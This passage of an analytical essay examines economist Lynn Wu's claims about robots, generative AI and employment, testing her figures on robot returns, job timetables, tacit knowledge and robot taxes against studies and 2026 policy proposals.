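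She expected robotics to lag because it lacks data. The internet is full of text and pictures, she told Bradlow, but someone has to record people and robots working together, which is expensive. Robots have still improved quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. General-purpose language models can control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is still far from reliable, and her ten-year forecast runs until 2033.

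She argued that AI will stay expensive because a few companies dominate each part of the industry. But prices had already fallen sharply when she said this. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. A firm's total bill can still rise, because newer systems do much more computing per task and people use them more.

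She based her claim about unsolvable problems on how AI learns. She told Wharton@Work that it needs examples that pair an input with the right output, such as photos labeled "cat", and that the world's hardest problems have no known output. But developers can also train a model by rewarding it for answers that pass an automatic check. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program tests each attempt, for example by running the code or verifying every step of a proof. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the successful attempts. This method doesn't require anyone to know the answer beforehand, as long as a computer can recognize a correct one.

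Mathematics suits this method well. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture is a famous problem about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In January 2025 Wu thought it was unclear whether AI would contribute to radical innovation at all. Her claim holds up better for problems that no program can check, such as how best to reorganize a company.

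### Two timetables

Wu has given two different estimates of how soon generative AI will affect jobs. In May 2023 she told Loney that the switch from steam to electricity took 30 or 40 years, long enough for existing workers to retire, but that this time firms would have five or ten years to retrain people (until 2028 to 2033). That November she told Bradlow that generative AI's real impact was "a decade or two" away (2033 to 2043). She compared it to the internet, which dates from the 1970s but didn't show its potential until around 2000.

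The two timetables could both be right if the shorter one describes when workers will need new skills and the longer one describes when firms will find the most valuable uses of AI. But Wu didn't make that distinction, and her case for urgency depends on the shorter timetable. If the main effects take 20 years, many of today's workers will have retired by then, as many workers did during electrification.

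Adoption so far looks more like the shorter one. About two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, according to a survey by Genre and Parpais (2026). Productivity gains have been slower to appear, and only 31% of those firms had seen any. If the fall in youth hiring is partly due to AI, the technology has already hurt young workers, although most firms have yet to benefit from it.

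## What does she advise firms, workers and policymakers to do?

Wu's first advice to firms is to study their own work before they buy a machine. She told Bradlow in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that 90% of the value comes from working out which parts of a process a robot could take over and how people and machines should work together. Buying expensive hardware and hiring a consultant is no substitute for that analysis. She said firms should ask the people who have done the work for years.

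Amazon did something like this in its warehouses. Staff used to walk from shelf to shelf, but Dixon describes how the company redesigned the work so that robots bring the goods to people, who pick and pack them. Tesla, by contrast, put so much automation into its Model 3 factory that production slowed, and it had to bring human workers back.

For the same reason, Wu warns firms not to buy robots just because a competitor has. But she also told Bradlow that adopters are "killing the competition", and told Loney that once one firm adopts, the others must follow. A manager who believes that will find it hard to spend a year studying the process first, and Wu doesn't say how long a firm can safely wait.

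She would also leave some dangerous steps to people, even where a machine could do them. This makes sense if the danger comes from a machine's mistake, but danger to the worker is a reason to automate. Dixon reports that safety is a main motive for buying robots in die casting, where foundry workers face intense heat and toxic fumes.

### Does a robot return ten times its cost?

Wu told Bradlow that the Canadian study found a tenfold return: "You put in one, you get ten back." She attributed one part of that return to the robot and nine to process improvement.

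The claim is odd because a firm that earns $10 from $1 of robots should buy more of them. Each extra robot will usually add less than the last, since the firm automates its most suitable tasks first. The firm should stop buying when the next dollar of robots brings in only a dollar, though the average robot may still earn far more than it costs at that point.

The Statistics Canada version of the study doesn't give a tenfold figure, but its numbers imply something similar. It puts robots at 0.05% of firms' input costs. Take a firm with revenue and costs of $100 million, which therefore spends $50,000 on robots. With 1% more robots it spends another $500. If revenue rises by 0.007%, as one of Dixon's estimates suggests, the firm takes in another $7,000 with the same staff, materials and other equipment. That is 14 times the cost. The multiple depends on the method:

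| Method | Extra revenue from 1% more robot capital | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare different firms | 0.019% | 38 |
| Compare each firm with itself over time | 0.007% | 14 |
| Use a statistical correction for changes in productivity that the data don't show | 0.008% | 16 |

One explanation is that the data leave out some of the investment. Redesigning a production line takes engineers' time, training and weeks of lost output, none of which counts as robot capital. If a firm spends $9 on these for every $1 it spends on robots, it only breaks even when it gets $10 back. Wu's own explanation is similar, but she makes the other $9 sound like a gain, when it may be largely a cost.

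The multiple falls from 38 to 14 when the researchers compare each firm with itself over time, which suggests that much of the raw return came from better firms buying more robots. That comparison still can't rule out a sudden rise in orders as a cause. The third method is meant to address this, but it depends on assumptions about how firms choose their inputs.

The 0.05% may also be misleading. If it is an average over all firms, most of which own no robots, then adopters spend a much larger share of their costs on robots. If adopters account for a tenth of all costs, for example, their share would be 0.5%, and the multiple would drop from 14 to 1.4.

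Wu did not measure the nine-to-one split either. She assumed that the robot earns back its own cost, "because that makes sense", and credited everything left over to process improvement. Dixon says that most productivity gains from new technology come from redesigning work, but cites earlier research for this. Studying the process first is still sensible advice, but the Canadian data can't show that it is worth nine times as much as the robot.

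### Job security and new roles

Wu told Wharton@Work in June 2024 that employees who expect to lose their jobs to AI won't use it successfully. She said employees need enough job security to experiment boldly and sometimes fail. She expects firms with this kind of culture to do much better than others in the same industry.

This advice is hard to reconcile with her forecast of fewer managers. Firms often rely on managers to reorganize work, but can't honestly promise them that their own posts will survive. A firm could promise them other jobs, or reduce their number by not replacing those who leave. But the number of managers at the Canadian workplaces with robots probably fell too fast for retirements alone to explain. Wu accepts that some positions will become obsolete, so she must have in mind security for the person rather than the position. She doesn't say what a firm should do with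 a supervisor who turns out to be a poor coach.

Wu suggests that firms move experienced workers to tasks that complement AI. A firm that dismisses them when their old tasks disappear may realize too late that it needed their knowledge. She also suggests giving top performers harder work. She said excellent programmers don't need AI to write better code, but it can free up time for them to design algorithms and whole systems.

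To fix the broken career ladder, Wu recommends creating new classes of jobs that combine people's existing skills with AI. She gave no example to Wharton@Work, but one might be a bookkeeper who used to enter invoices and now checks the AI's entries and settles disputes with suppliers. In the Knowledge at Wharton podcast with Loney, she mentioned robot technicians and people who study production processes to see where robots could help. She says such jobs need new training but not necessarily more education.

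These jobs would restore workers' chances of promotion only if packers and clerks could get them and would earn more than they do now. Wu doesn't name a firm that has managed this. In 2021 she told Knowledge at Wharton only that employers need to revisit the implicit promise of promotion.

Wu also wants firms to protect radical innovation. According to Knowledge at Wharton in January 2025, she attributes about 80% of innovation to tweaking or recombining existing things. AI is very good at this, and can produce ten versions of an advertisement where a team used to make one. The other 20% is completely new, and she said it needs protecting "more than before".

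She doesn't explain how to protect it. The danger is presumably that cheap improvements will draw money away from slower, riskier projects. That could happen even if AI proves capable of radical innovation, because a manager with a quarterly target may still prefer the ten advertisements.

### What should workers do?

Wu advises workers to use AI to complement their own work, either by getting more done with language models or by designing better ways to organize work around them. Such work may have drawbacks, since Statistics Canada reports that workers at firms with robots have less predictable schedules.

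She also tells them to build up tacit knowledge. She told Bradlow that the best source is long experience in one firm or industry, since that knowledge doesn't transfer easily to outsiders.

Tacit knowledge of one firm protects workers against machines but ties them to their employer. According to Wu, the firms that lay people off are those that fail to adopt robots. A machinist at Birch, the chair maker without robots, may know every quirk of its old lathes, but that knowledge will be worth little if Birch closes. Knowing an industry is safer than knowing one firm, though neither helps a 22-year-old who can't get hired.

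Bradlow added that if unwritten knowledge protects workers, they have a reason not to share it, and he asked whether anyone had studied such strategic behavior. Wu was sure that someone had, and mentioned research from the 1960s and 1970s that needs updating. She expected the behavior to become more common because many firms now use people to train robots.

Her advice to workers conflicts with her advice to firms. She tells firms to learn the process from people who have done it for years, but those people are safer if they keep some of that knowledge to themselves.

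Suppose a technician knows a trick that would save her firm $20,000 a year. She earns $10,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, and explaining the trick would raise her chance of losing her job by 30 percentage points. Sharing it would cost her $3,000 a year on average, so she says nothing and the firm misses out on the $20,000 a year.

The worker and the firm would both be better off if the firm paid her $5,000 a year for the trick or guaranteed her job. But once she has explained it, the firm no longer needs to keep its word. A contract might persuade her to explain it, but a vague promise of a supportive culture won't. This is a stronger argument for job security than Wu's, because security also gets the firm the knowledge it needs for its redesign.

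Individual performance pay, which Wu says is more common at firms with robots, makes the problem worse. Someone who earns more by outperforming colleagues has a reason to hide tricks from them too. People whose work the employer records, such as the customer support agents, can't keep their tricks secret.

### Would a robot tax protect jobs?

Wu told Loney that taxing firms that buy robots would be "the exactly wrong thing to do". She named Bill Gates, Bill de Blasio and Bernie Sanders as supporters of the idea. She argued that they want to preserve jobs, but the tax would punish the wrong employers, because the firms with robots are hiring and the jobs are disappearing at other firms.

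This assumes that robots cause the hiring. If growing orders lead firms both to buy robots and to hire, as the French research suggests, a tax on robots would reduce employment less than she thinks.

It also assumes that job losses at other firms shouldn't be attributed to robots. But Wu says these firms lay people off because adopters have taken their customers. In the example of the two chair makers, a tax that stopped Ash from buying robots would lead to ten fewer jobs if most of Ash's extra customers were new to the market, and 20 more if most came from Birch.

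NYU Stern's *Tax not the robots* makes much the same argument against a robot tax as Wu, but concedes that firms adopting robots may gain at the expense of other firms. It adds that "robot" is hard to define, so a tax could hit some industries harder than others regardless of their effect on workers. A fuller version, published by Brookings under the same title, raises the possibility of subsidies to help more firms adopt robots.

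Wu made a better argument to Bradlow about AI in general. She said that if the United States doesn't use it, other countries will. If a tax keeps Ash from automating, a foreign chair maker with robots may take customers from both Ash and Birch.

### The case for a small tax

Economists who favor a robot tax often care more about who gains and loses than about the number of jobs. Wu's finding that middle-skilled workers lose out somewhat supports their case, even though she also finds that total employment rises at firms that adopt robots.

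*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which automation keeps getting cheaper and people choose their skills. In the model, inequality could rise enormously under the current US tax system. The best policy in the model is to tax robots while today's routine workers are still working. Those workers can no longer move into other occupations, and the tax slows the fall in demand for their labor. Once they have retired, the best tax on robots is zero.

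Wu's warning that today's workers won't have time to retire first fits this model well, because Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a temporary tax to help workers who are stuck in shrinking occupations for years.

The right tax on robots may be small. MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* reports that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put it at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, given current US income taxes, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. They also treat technological progress as always welcome in their paper, so, like Wu, they don't want to stop automation.

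The US tax system already favors machines over workers. BU Today's *We are paying for robots to take our jobs* cites a 2020 estimate that US taxes were 25.5 to 33.5% on labor and about 5% on software and equipment. The researchers calculated that removing this bias could raise employment by up to 6%. Governments could remove it by cutting taxes on labor, without defining what counts as a robot.

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar US manufacturers on either side of state borders. A 10% higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8%. This suggests that taxing robots would slow adoption, as Wu fears, and that cheaper labor would too.

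### Proposals in 2026

American politicians now mostly propose taxing AI companies rather than the factories that buy robots. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described plans to tax data centers' energy use and AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. In August, Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill against mass unemployment caused by AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, with the tax paying for work in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax large technology firms and use the money to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

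Wu's objection applies less directly to these plans, although AI companies would probably pass some of a token tax on to the firms that use their products. The tax would also treat all uses alike, whether a nurse drafts notes with AI or a firm replaces its clerks with it.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists four taxes aimed at employers: a robot tax, equal taxation of labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. If Wu is right about where layoffs happen, a layoff tax would fall mainly on struggling firms like Birch, while Ash would pay nothing.

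Ramzanali also worries that public services could lose funding even as the economy grows, because about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. Taxing companies that replace workers with AI is popular, at least in polls by campaign groups. In one, 69% of working-class voters supported such a tax on large corporations to fund support for workers.

### What does waiting cost?

Wu told Bradlow that policymakers need "large empirical evidence first" before making significant changes. She accepts that AI will do some harm, but doesn't want governments to kill AI before they know how much harm it will do. She cites as an example the prediction that robots would destroy 40 to 50% of jobs, which she says her own research contradicted.

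Yet six months earlier she had told Loney that firms had five or ten years to retrain their workers. Good evidence can take longer than that to emerge. Her own findings on managers and skills appeared 15 years after the survey behind them ended. More than three and a half years after she gave the warning, researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in youth hiring.

Waiting also makes some policies less useful. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a robot tax helps only while today's routine workers are still working, so each year of delay leaves fewer people to help. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, found that the best tax may shrink as automation deepens, even while inequality rises. A government that waits for undeniable damage could miss the period when the tax would do the most good. Acting early can also do harm if the tax holds back firms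 that would have hired.

Some policies avoid much of this dilemma because they take effect only if things go wrong. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. The bill would cost little if AI does no harm. But a rule based on the overall jobless rate might miss the harm that worries Wu most, because workers who can't get promoted still have jobs.

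Retraining is harder to postpone, because a two-year course has to start by 2026 to finish by 2028, the early end of her range. Wu offers no evidence that retraining works for people whose jobs AI threatens, and she doesn't say who should pay for it or what it should teach. The Canadian survey gives one reason to be wary of leaving it to employers. Firms that invested in robots provided more computer and professional training but didn't clearly increase apprenticeships, which are more likely to help a packer move into a better job.

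In her interviews with Knowledge at Wharton and Wharton@Work, Wu does not offer a detailed program for government. She advises policymakers against a robot tax and hasty regulation, and asks them to watch closely. She leaves rebuilding the career ladder to firms, although a firm that pays to train a packer as a technician may lose that worker to a competitor that did not pay for the training.
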